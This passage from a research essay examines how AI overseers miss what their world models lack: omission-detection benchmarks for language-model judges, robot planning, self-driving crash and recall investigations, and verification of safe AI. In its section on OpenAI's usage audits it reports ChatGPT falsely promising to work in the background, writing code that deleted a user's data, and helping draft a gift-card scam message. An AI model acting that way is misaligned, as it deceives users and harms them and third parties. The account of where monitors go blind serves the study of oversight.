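In one demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds without knowing what the "increase" button did. It guessed that each press added 10 seconds, pressed the button, saw the display rise by 5, and corrected its model. The prediction error led directly to the right repair because the robot already knew which quantity the button should change.

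Planners that could not add guesses consistently failed in simulated tasks. Treating guesses as uncertain also worked better than treating them as facts, in simulation and in five household tasks with a real robot. Each robot task had only three trials, and the experimenters retried failed physical movements until they worked, so the results measure planning more than overall reliability.

HUME depends heavily on the language model's prior knowledge. For example, the model guesses that a drink is in the fridge because drinks are usually kept there. In one simulation, Xiao and colleagues replaced the names of half the appliances with numbers, so the language model could no longer infer from the word "toaster" what an appliance did. The robot then had to try appliances to learn their effects. If the language model gives no condition for checking a guess, however, the system assumes the guess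 is true without testing it.

The language model also does not have to discover which concept is missing, because Xiao and colleagues require the instruction to name every missing object type and property, such as "zero-sugar" or "heated". They also assume the language model will guess correctly within a limited number of attempts. An instruction to carry a shelf through aisle 7 does not mention oil, so nothing would prompt HUME to propose a spill. Even if it did propose one, the real robot's object detector would find the spill only if spills were on its finite list of object types.

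HUME starts when it cannot reach a goal, whereas an overseer usually starts from an unexplained observation. As future work, Xiao and colleagues suggest using failed actions to identify missing concepts. In the warehouse, a large prediction error could prompt a language model to list possible reasons why robot 2 is late. The overseer could then choose a test to distinguish between these reasons, as Kong and colleagues do with listed faults. It would find the true cause only if that cause was among the guesses and the overseer could recognise it from sensor data. In one of HUME's failures, the robot picked up a fish burger, wrongly confirmed that it was chicken, and carried on with the task.

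## Experiments on whether language models notice omissions

HUME used a language model to guess what a robot's world model lacked. Language models also act as overseers when they review work such as code, reports and plans. Suppose a language model compares the warehouse's shift report with the radio log every evening. One evening, the log contains a cleaner's message about oil in aisle 7, but the report does not mention it.

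An omission from a report resembles a gap in the overseer's own world model because, unlike a false statement, it leaves nothing on the page to check. However, the report's reviewer has two advantages over the warehouse overseer, since it already has the concept of an oil spill and has a second document that mentions the oil. Finding omissions in documents should therefore be easier than finding gaps in one's own concepts. A model that fails at the first task is unlikely to do well at the second, but success at the first doesn't rule out failure at the second.

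### Naming the lines that someone removed

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very simple version of the task. Language models received an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and had to list exactly the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). A short conventional program could solve every case by comparing the two versions line by line.

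The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both misses and false alarms.

| Model | Average | Numbers | Poems | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 95.4 | 87.3 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 96.0 | 72.7 | 40.0 |
| o3-mini | 60.7 | 78.1 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 54.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 58.7 | 32.8 | 29.0 |
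| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.4 | 29.5 | 38.7 | 23.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 21.9 | 4.9 | 17.3 |

The other seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 3 mini, QwQ-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 235B, with averages between 23.1 and 44.5. All 14 models are now old. In June 2026 the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still gave 71.2 as the top score and listed no newer models. The table is therefore weak evidence about what current models can do.

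For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems and code changes instead of deleting lines. The three models they tested scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. Their scores for deleted lines were 56.9% lower on average. This comparison probably exaggerates how much harder deletions are to notice, since a line from Harry Potter stands out in an old poem even to someone who has never seen the original.

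Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on the text in their input. The model gives each piece of text a key and draws most on the pieces whose keys best match its current query. A deleted line has no key in the shortened copy, so there is nothing to match. To test this, the researchers put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Scores rose by 41.9% on average, and the score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3.

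The improvement is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it, because a marker would also help a human reader by showing where to look. Markers cannot solve the problem, since whoever inserts them must already know where the gaps are. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a reviewer would have difficulty finding a single omission in a long report.

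### Omissions in clinical notes

In AbsenceBench, missing lines could be found by matching exact words, but a reviewer usually has to recognise that a fact is missing when the report and its source are worded differently. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this problem in medicine, where AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the notes. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. The usual automated safeguard is a judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems.

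Fox and colleagues needed notes with known omissions to test judges. They could not use clinicians' own notes as the standard, because all 98 that they audited differed materially from their transcripts, so they listed the facts that each transcript established and corrected the notes to match. They then made 500 pairs, each consisting of a clean note and a copy with one error. The error was an omission in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202. Removing a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed a later check.

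The eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices:

- The judge checks only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether anything important is missing.
- It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10.
- It answers once, or eight times with the answers combined.

All eight designs used the same GPT-family model with reasoning switched off. Fox and colleagues measured paired discrimination, which is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. On 495 of the pairs, the designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The four designs with an instruction to look for omissions still scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on them. The other four had no such instruction, so their low scores are unsurprising.

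None of the eight designs would be much use to a clinic, where a judge sees a single note and has no clean version to compare it with. When judging single notes, the best of the scoring designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones. The two yes-or-no designs that looked for omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the clean ones.

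Changing the instructions helped little. The prompt for one commercially used judge included a line stating that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line did not improve the judge's paired discrimination, and explicitly asking it to report omissions raised the score only to 0.556. A program that automatically rewrote prompts produced no gain that held up on new consultations. Reasoning helped more, raising one plain judge from 0.57 to 0.67 on held-out pairs. The choice of model also mattered. A Gemini-family judge, like the others, did much better on added content than on omissions, but one of its designs caught about 20% of omissions with a false alarm rate below 4%.

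Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers, but they cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The task and texts were different, so this is only a hint that people, unlike the judges, do not find omissions especially hard to catch.

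### Checking facts one at a time

Fox and colleagues had more success when they replaced the question "is anything missing?" with a series of narrower ones. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note.
2. A second pass removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades how serious it would be to omit each remaining one.
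3. A model checks whether each fact is in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

A typical check is whether the note records the patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. The pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean notes. Each flag names the missing fact.

A second method uses a single prompt for the same procedure, asking the model to list the transcript's facts and then look for each in the note. The automatic prompt-writing program had produced this prompt earlier, but the prompt worked well only after Fox and colleagues let the model reason. The method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones, at about a tenth of the pipeline's cost per note. However, it outputs only a score, so a clinician would still have to find what was missing.

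The list of facts helped more when each fact was judged separately. On the held-out pairs, a plain judge had a paired discrimination of 0.57 for omissions. Adding the list to its prompt, while still asking for one overall score, raised this to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79.

How the system combines the verdicts also matters. With about 38 facts per note, a single missing fact barely changes the average. On the held-out notes, flagging those with a low average caught 7.6% of omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%. Both methods used the same verdicts and had a false alarm rate of 2.1%.

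One objection is that the pipeline starts by listing facts from the transcript, which is also how Fox and colleagues started building the test. They reply that a separately written fact-checking recipe had similar paired discrimination. They add that a physician sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where it and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician did not know which system gave which verdict, but was one of the study's authors.

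A better test, on 261 notes from commercial scribes, had less encouraging results. The false alarm rate rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single prompt, probably because real notes leave out many more facts than the corrected ones. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. The best of the eight ordinary designs caught 29.9%, with a false alarm rate of 9.8%. The single prompt still did better, but by much less than in the first test.

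Both methods usually miss the omission when a fact is missing from its main place in the note but still appears elsewhere. For example, the allergy may be missing from the patient's history while the treatment plan still mentions avoiding clindamycin because of it. A check for the allergy anywhere in the note will find it. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full set, the remaining mention was under a different heading, where someone looking up the patient's history might not see it. A careful reader could still find the fact, so it is debatable whether these notes are deficient. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately.

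The pipeline is also poor at detecting invented content, because adding a false statement to a note does not remove any fact on the list. Its paired discrimination for added or altered content was 0.66, worse than all eight ordinary designs. An overseer that uses such a list to find missing things needs another check for things that should not be there.

### Reviewing a list when there is no source

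A reviewer with a transcript can get its list of facts from the transcript. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, studied what happens when the reviewer has to supply the missing items itself. They gave language models answer keys that were supposed to contain every English word with a particular meaning. Some keys were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some had two right words removed. The models had to name any words that should be removed or added.

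| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words recovered | Unneeded additions per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model recovered more missing words, but it also proposed far more words for keys that were already correct. Some of these extra words may be valid synonyms, because Chen and colleagues took the correct answers from WordNet, an incomplete lexical database.

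They therefore ran another test in which a simple rule settled every answer. GPT-5.1 saw 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that fit. It caught 94% of planted wrong words and 64% of planted omissions, but it also proposed removals from 64% of the correct lists and additions to 54%. It therefore caught wrong words 30 percentage points more often than it raised false alarms about them. For omissions the difference was 9 points, which is within the margin of error.

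Even an ideal reviewer could not certify that a key is complete without further information. Suppose it can judge perfectly whether any word it thinks of belongs in the key. Two possible correct keys could differ only in a word it has not thought of, so it would get the same answers for both and could not tell which was right. If it knew that the key should have six words and counted five, it would detect the omission but not know the missing word. Ben-David and colleagues' learner was in the same position when it knew that a category had a third member but not which number it was.

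Repeated reviews that only remove wrong entries can make a list look better, but they never restore missing ones. Asking the same model for more lists can still leave entries missing. When Chen and colleagues combined ten lists from one model, the result contained at most 55% of the right answers.

Models can avoid the problem when a compact rule defines the list. Three Qwen models scored between 0.26 and 0.48 out of 1 when they listed the words that fit a rule, but at least 0.98 when they wrote the rule as a short program. Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score for listing words from 0.67 to 0.98. It helped less reliably with writing software tests, where the model had to work out from a description what a correct program should do. Reasoning improved Claude Opus 4.8's tests considerably but did not improve GPT-5.1's. Listing the hazards that could occur in a warehouse is more like writing software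 tests, since no short rule generates every hazard.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Suppose a language model must approve a robot's route, but nobody has recorded the weight of the robot's load. If the model notes in its reasoning that the weight is missing, then assumes 20 kilograms and approves the route, detecting the omission has not made the robot any safer.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models on questions that lacked necessary information, including mathematical problems and medical cases. Another language model read their reasoning and judged whether they had noticed the gap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B noticed the missing information in 45.3% of cases but declined to answer in only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%.

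Gu and colleagues then trained the models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if they decided it was not. After training, the models almost always declined to answer when they noticed the gap. The DeepSeek model noticed it in 88.7% of cases and declined in 88.5%, while the Qwen model noticed it in 72.9% and declined in 72.4%.

The training mainly changed what the Qwen model did after detecting missing information. Instructing the untrained model to check for missing information had already raised detection to 72.8%, but it declined to answer in only 65.8% of cases. The training also made both models less accurate on questions that did contain enough information. The share of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen, partly because the trained models declined to answer some of these questions. An overseer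 trained this way would stop more dangerous routes, but also more safe ones.

### Leaving out what the task does not mention

Language models also leave things out of their own reports. *IatroBench* (2026) scored the clinical answers of six models for harm, and all six did worse on harm from omissions than on harm from what they wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest score for harm from omissions, at 0.79, but it scored only 0.16 for harm from what it wrote.

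Models make some of these omissions even when they have the relevant knowledge. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of scans that each included a lung nodule and an unrelated dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When Shin asked for all significant findings, four models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When Shin instead asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the rate fell to 8% for GPT-4o, 9% for GPT-4o mini, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 53% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

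Shin repeated the test with three stronger models on 24 of the descriptions. When told to focus on the nodule, GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding in its usable answers, although only nine of these were available for comparison with the ordinary work-up request. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%. Claude still reported the finding 96% of the time when the instructions explicitly forbade this.

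A model told to report only the nodule is arguably just following instructions when it omits something else. An omission after an ordinary request for a work-up is more worrying, because the doctor would still want to hear about a collapsed lung. An overseer's failure to report something therefore does not prove that it is missing from the overseer's world model. For example, an overseer told to check whether routes cross shelves might recognise the oil in a camera image and never mention it.

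Shin also tried adding a critic. After GPT-4o mini wrote reports focused on the nodule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each scan description for critical findings the report had omitted. The critic recovered the dangerous finding in all 24 cases. On 24 similar descriptions without a second finding, it raised three false alerts (about 12%).

This critic did far better than the judges of clinical notes, although its task was also open-ended. The most likely reason is that each scan description was short and contained one life-threatening finding, whereas a consultation establishes dozens of facts of varying importance. The critic could succeed by looking for something alarming in the scan description and then checking whether the report mentioned it.

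### The list becomes the new limit

The reviewers reliably identified omissions only when they had another source for the missing item, such as a transcript, a scan description or a rule. A reviewer can list the items that source says should be present and check the document for each one. The list has to be independent of the document under review. If Fox and colleagues' pipeline had taken its facts from the note instead of the transcript, every check would have passed, whatever the note left out.

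The reviewer can then find only omissions of things on the list. In a test on 27 consultations, Fox and colleagues' method for extracting facts recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had written down from the transcripts. But if a doctor never asks about allergies and the patient never mentions one, the allergy is in neither the transcript nor the list, so the reviewer can't detect that the note omits it.

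The same applies to the shift report in the warehouse. A reviewer checking the report against the radio log will notice that it leaves out the oil if the cleaner reported it. If nobody did, the reviewer can conclude that the floor is clear only by treating the log as complete, which is the closed-world assumption again. An inventory from a separate inspection could add the oil to the list, but only if the inspector looked at the floor.

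## What crashes, recalls and live monitoring show about deployed systems

In most of the experiments, researchers chose what to hide from the system or change around it. Crashes on public roads are unplanned, so they can expose gaps that no researcher would have thought to test. Automated vehicles act on a constantly updated list of nearby objects, and they are the best documented deployed systems of this kind because US agencies publish crash investigations and recall filings. The important facts in each case are what the sensors captured, what the vehicle's model represented, and how the vehicle could still respond.

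### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 110 metres away, so this was not a silent failure, in which an object detector finds nothing.

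The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It assigned most objects a goal, such as travelling along the lane, and combined the goal with the object's past positions to predict a path. An object classified as "other" got no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

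| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the SUV's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between staying still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Staying still, partly in the SUV's lane |
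| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, since the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. Even if the software had classified her correctly, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

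The model was missing one of the ways pedestrians behave. It was not missing the woman herself, who was on the software's list of objects, or the category she belonged to, since the software had one for pedestrians. Each time the software reclassified her, the model also lacked her past movement, which is closer to a missing variable.

Losing the past positions also weakened the best evidence that the model was wrong. The software kept predicting that the woman would stay still or travel along the next lane, but she kept walking towards the SUV's path. A monitor that compared each prediction with her later positions would have found repeated errors. The changes in how the software classified her were also a warning, since no real object turns from a vehicle into something else several times in about a second.

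At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that she would be fully in the SUV's lane, which made that plan impossible, and it detected an emergency for the first time. The SUV was then about 22 metres away, travelling at 43 mph, and needed about 26 metres to stop at the software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared.

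The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the pause gave the system time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over. After the pause, the software could not avoid the crash within its limits. Its design did not allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

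Two other overseers might have helped. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. The operator in the driver's seat was looking towards her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives her distraction as the probable cause and concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The gap in the software's model was therefore one cause among several. An operator who knew that pedestrians jaywalk and was watching the road could have compensated for it.

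Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second pause. When Uber replayed the sensor data through a newer version, it classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The replay is good evidence that Uber fixed the known fault, but weak evidence about how the software would handle the next unexpected behaviour, because the engineers already knew what the test would contain.

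### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from two investigators' reports that Cruise had commissioned. Measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her, the main events were:

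- **7.9 seconds before:** The woman entered a crosswalk ahead of the robotaxi, against the pedestrian signal. The robotaxi was already tracking her. It predicted that she would be out of its lane in time and kept accelerating.
- **4.8 seconds before:** The paths it predicted for her and for a human-driven Nissan in the next lane pointed to a possible collision, but the software did not consider that the two might collide.
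- **2.9 seconds before:** The Nissan hit her.
- **2.0 seconds before:** The robotaxi lost track of her. From then on, it recognised her only intermittently.
- **0.78 seconds before:** She entered the robotaxi's lane about 6.5 metres ahead. Braking at once would have avoided contact, but the robotaxi sped up slightly.
- **0.25 seconds before:** The robotaxi sent commands to brake and steer.
- **Impact:** It hit her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then ran over her. The software wrongly identified a side impact.
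- **1.8 seconds after:** Having stopped for about a twentieth of a second, the robotaxi began to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 6 metres.
- **8.8 seconds after:** It came to rest.

This is a clear case of a missing individual. The woman belonged to a familiar kind and had been in the robotaxi's model for more than half a minute before she dropped out of it. The robotaxi then behaved as though the closed-world assumption were true. Its model had nobody under the vehicle, so it treated pulling over, a fallback meant to reduce risk, as safe.

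The sensors captured evidence of the woman that the model did not keep. The vehicle's own body largely hid her from the lidar (laser sensors that measure distance) near the moment of impact, but a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

Cruise employees described tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic". Koopman replies that the software should not have "forgotten" someone whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away. His reply is convincing because it does not require better tracking. Under a presumption of no change like the one McCarthy and Hayes suggested, the software would assume that a person who disappears from the sensor data is still nearby until it has evidence that they have left. The robotaxi could then have treated the pedestrian's position as uncertain,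 as the warehouse overseer does when robot 2's radio drops out.

The robotaxi twice responded to something it had not identified. Just before impact, it braked for "occupied space", an unclassified obstacle that the software treated as a possible vulnerable road user. Later, one front wheel spun while the woman's body was resisting the vehicle's movement. The software detected the slip and brought the vehicle to a gradual stop, without recognising that anyone was trapped. Without that stop, the vehicle might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. Wheel slip is a kind of prediction error, because the vehicle's movement does not match the rotation of its wheels. Both reactions show that a deployed system can detect a problem without identifying it, though neither came early enough to prevent serious injury.

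Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see from the video that the robotaxi had hit a pedestrian, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman warns that the investigators' technical report is heavily redacted and that readers should assume both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The sequence of events is therefore more certain than any explanation of why the software lost track of the pedestrian.

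### Recalls since then

A similar fault appeared in another company's vehicles 19 months later. On 8 May 2025, someone on an electric scooter ran into a stopped robotaxi operated by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the fallen rider. In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Zoox acknowledged that a vehicle setting off from a stop could lose track of a person lying immediately next to it (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). Zoox updated the software within two weeks.

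Many recalls that look like gaps in a world model have other causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The model represented the flood, so the fault lay in the decision to continue. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo vehicle that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025 but moved off before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The vehicle had evidently detected the bus, although the slowdown does not prove that it had detected the arm.

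#### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's problems with freeway construction zones are harder to classify. In April 2026, six of its vehicles drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes closed for active construction.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the Phoenix vehicles did not recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, it says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If the software recognised the zone and entered it to avoid something else, nothing was missing from its model. The filing does not establish in how many of the seven cases this happened.

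Waymo's software already had some ability to recognize construction zones, because the remedy improved that ability, so these zones were not a kind of entity missing from its model. The remedy also made vehicles slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, so slowing down no longer required a confident detection. Waymo also took steps outside the driving software to identify planned construction zones and keep vehicles out of them. Every affected vehicle had the new software by 29 June.

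*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that closed-lane incidents recurred in the autumn, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. In November it recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles without a final fix. It is unclear whether the new incidents had the same causes as the earlier ones, but correcting the failures found in spring did not make the vehicles reliable at recognising or avoiding closed lanes.

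The second recall in November followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The robotaxi had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This could be another case of a person dropping out of the model once the sensors could no longer detect them, but the evidence is weak because the software might have kept the officer in its model and chosen the wrong action.

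#### A fire scene behind smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, where nobody had yet put out cones. The robotaxi drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it back out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which covers 105 vehicles, says that the software might not detect heavy smoke, but also that the update "enhances existing capability" to detect it. Smoke was therefore probably already a category in the software's model, but the software failed to recognise it on this occasion. The fire scene was a separate gap because the smoke hid it. An overseer can't list what is behind smoke, but if it recognises the smoke, it can treat the area behind it as unobserved instead of empty.

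Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that, a week before the recall, the top US vehicle safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. That is a much broader type of event, so the official's statement doesn't contradict Zoox's finding.

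### From cases to rates

The reports on Waymo describe 24 vehicles or incidents involving closed lanes: six in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area and eleven in the autumn. They prove that the failure happens and that it recurred after a repair, but they don't show how often it happens, because that also depends on how many closed lanes the vehicles encountered. Twenty-four failures would be a rate of 2.4% in 1,000 encounters, but 0.024% in 100,000. The number of recalled vehicles doesn't help to estimate the rate, since it includes every vehicle running the software.

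A vehicle can also have serious gaps in its model and still be safer than a human driver on average. Rivers quotes Waymo's claim that its vehicles are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if correct, the figure covers all of Waymo's driving, most of which may involve nothing unfamiliar.

Failures that injure no one, like the Waymo incidents, enter the record only if somebody notices them. A robotaxi between construction cones is easy to notice. In Tempe, the software might have made the same errors about a jaywalker who crossed a few seconds earlier and reached the other side safely, which would have looked like normal driving to a bystander.

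Uber's earlier incidents illustrate how little we can learn from a short log. Before the fatal crash, its test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. By the NTSB's count, another vehicle hit the Uber vehicle from behind in 25 of them and sideswiped it in eight, and a passing pedestrian damaged a stopped Uber vehicle in two. In one of the remaining two, an Uber vehicle hit a bent post. In the other, an operator swerving away from an oncoming vehicle hit a parked car.

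If we treat these as five types, two of which appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident would be of a new type is 2/37, or about 5%. This estimate is very imprecise because there were so few incidents, and it could not be used to predict that the next type of incident would be a pedestrian's death.

### Finding unknown misbehaviour from users' reactions

A company that runs a chatbot can search its own records systematically, without waiting for an accident or a complaint. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI did this with ChatGPT. The method has three steps:

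1. AI judges, which are reasoning models, read past conversations from users whose settings allow it and look for signs that the user's mood worsened.
2. For each such conversation, the judge considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. It quotes the evidence and describes what went wrong.
3. The system groups the diagnoses to find common problems.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for a program to delete selected data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so a judge reading only the code could easily have accepted it. The mistake became clear when the user complained that all the data had gone.

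In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours and grew increasingly frustrated. In a third conversation, it ended almost every message with the same offer instead of taking the obvious next step. Each offer was harmless by itself, but the user objected after eight consecutive turns.

Like robot 2's delay in the oily aisle, these reactions are useful because they don't depend on the monitor's categories. A user who loses data will be upset even if no one had listed destructive spreadsheet code as a risk.

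Identifying the cause still depends on the judge's concepts. In a test with problems human experts had labelled, GPT-5 found more of the real problems than the older models o3 and o1 did, without excessive false alarms, and its severity ratings were closer to the experts'. The judges also compared conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and found differences that users and OpenAI had already reported. This is good evidence that the judges detect real changes in behaviour, but only for changes people already knew about.

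Most of the published examples also break existing rules in the Model Spec, such as the rules to be honest and to consider uncertainty. So the method seems better established for finding unexpected examples of known kinds of misbehaviour than for finding new kinds. The repeated offers come closer to a new kind, since Sheahan classes them as only a borderline violation.

A worsening mood is also a weak signal by itself, because people get upset for many reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Sheahan does not give the underlying rate of violations. If 2% of other conversations contained a violation, about 4% of those with a worsening mood would, and the judge would have to reject the other 96%.

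The larger problem is that harmed users may seem content, for example when they believe a confident false answer or enjoy undeserved praise. Sheahan reports that the judges found some problems users apparently had not noticed, but the search started with conversations in which the user's mood had worsened for some reason.

People outside a conversation cannot react in it. In one case, ChatGPT helped a user write a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The system flagged the conversation only because the user's messages expressed distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". It might have missed the same request from a cheerful user, even if the recipient was harmed.

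## How oversight systems can be designed for an incomplete world model

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a guard for self-driving cars that checks each manoeuvre against a model of the car's surroundings, so the guard is only as complete as that model. The guard is in charge and is the best-understood component, but it depends on the perception system that builds the model, which is the least understood. Engineers can verify the guard but not the perception system, because nobody can analyse a large neural network in that way and tests cover only a fraction of the scenes the car will encounter.

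### What a proof about a model covers

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar arrangement for AI systems in general. It has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

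In the warehouse, the specification might be that no moving robot touches a shelf or another robot. A proof would cover every combination of speeds, positions and delays that the model allows, which testing could never do. It would establish A → [α]S, which means that if the conditions A hold at the start, the safety property S holds after every possible run of the model α. If α contains only three robots, the proof does not cover a fourth.

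Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates the limits of formal proof with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems. It can prove that a simulated ball never bounces higher than the point it fell from. Renaming the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and rerunning the proof would show nothing about a car's safety, because the model still describes a ball. Better theorem provers make such proofs easier to produce, but they don't make the model more complete.

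Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. They acknowledge that the verifier cannot prove this, because it works only with the model. To allow for error, they suggest assuming that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan proved safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

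If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the overseer takes one step a second, this lower bound is about 70% after an hour and 6% after an eight-hour shift. The true probability of staying safe may be much higher, since many errors in a model do no harm. ε is also hard to estimate, for the same reason that the probability of a catch-all hypothesis is.

### Checking the model while the system runs

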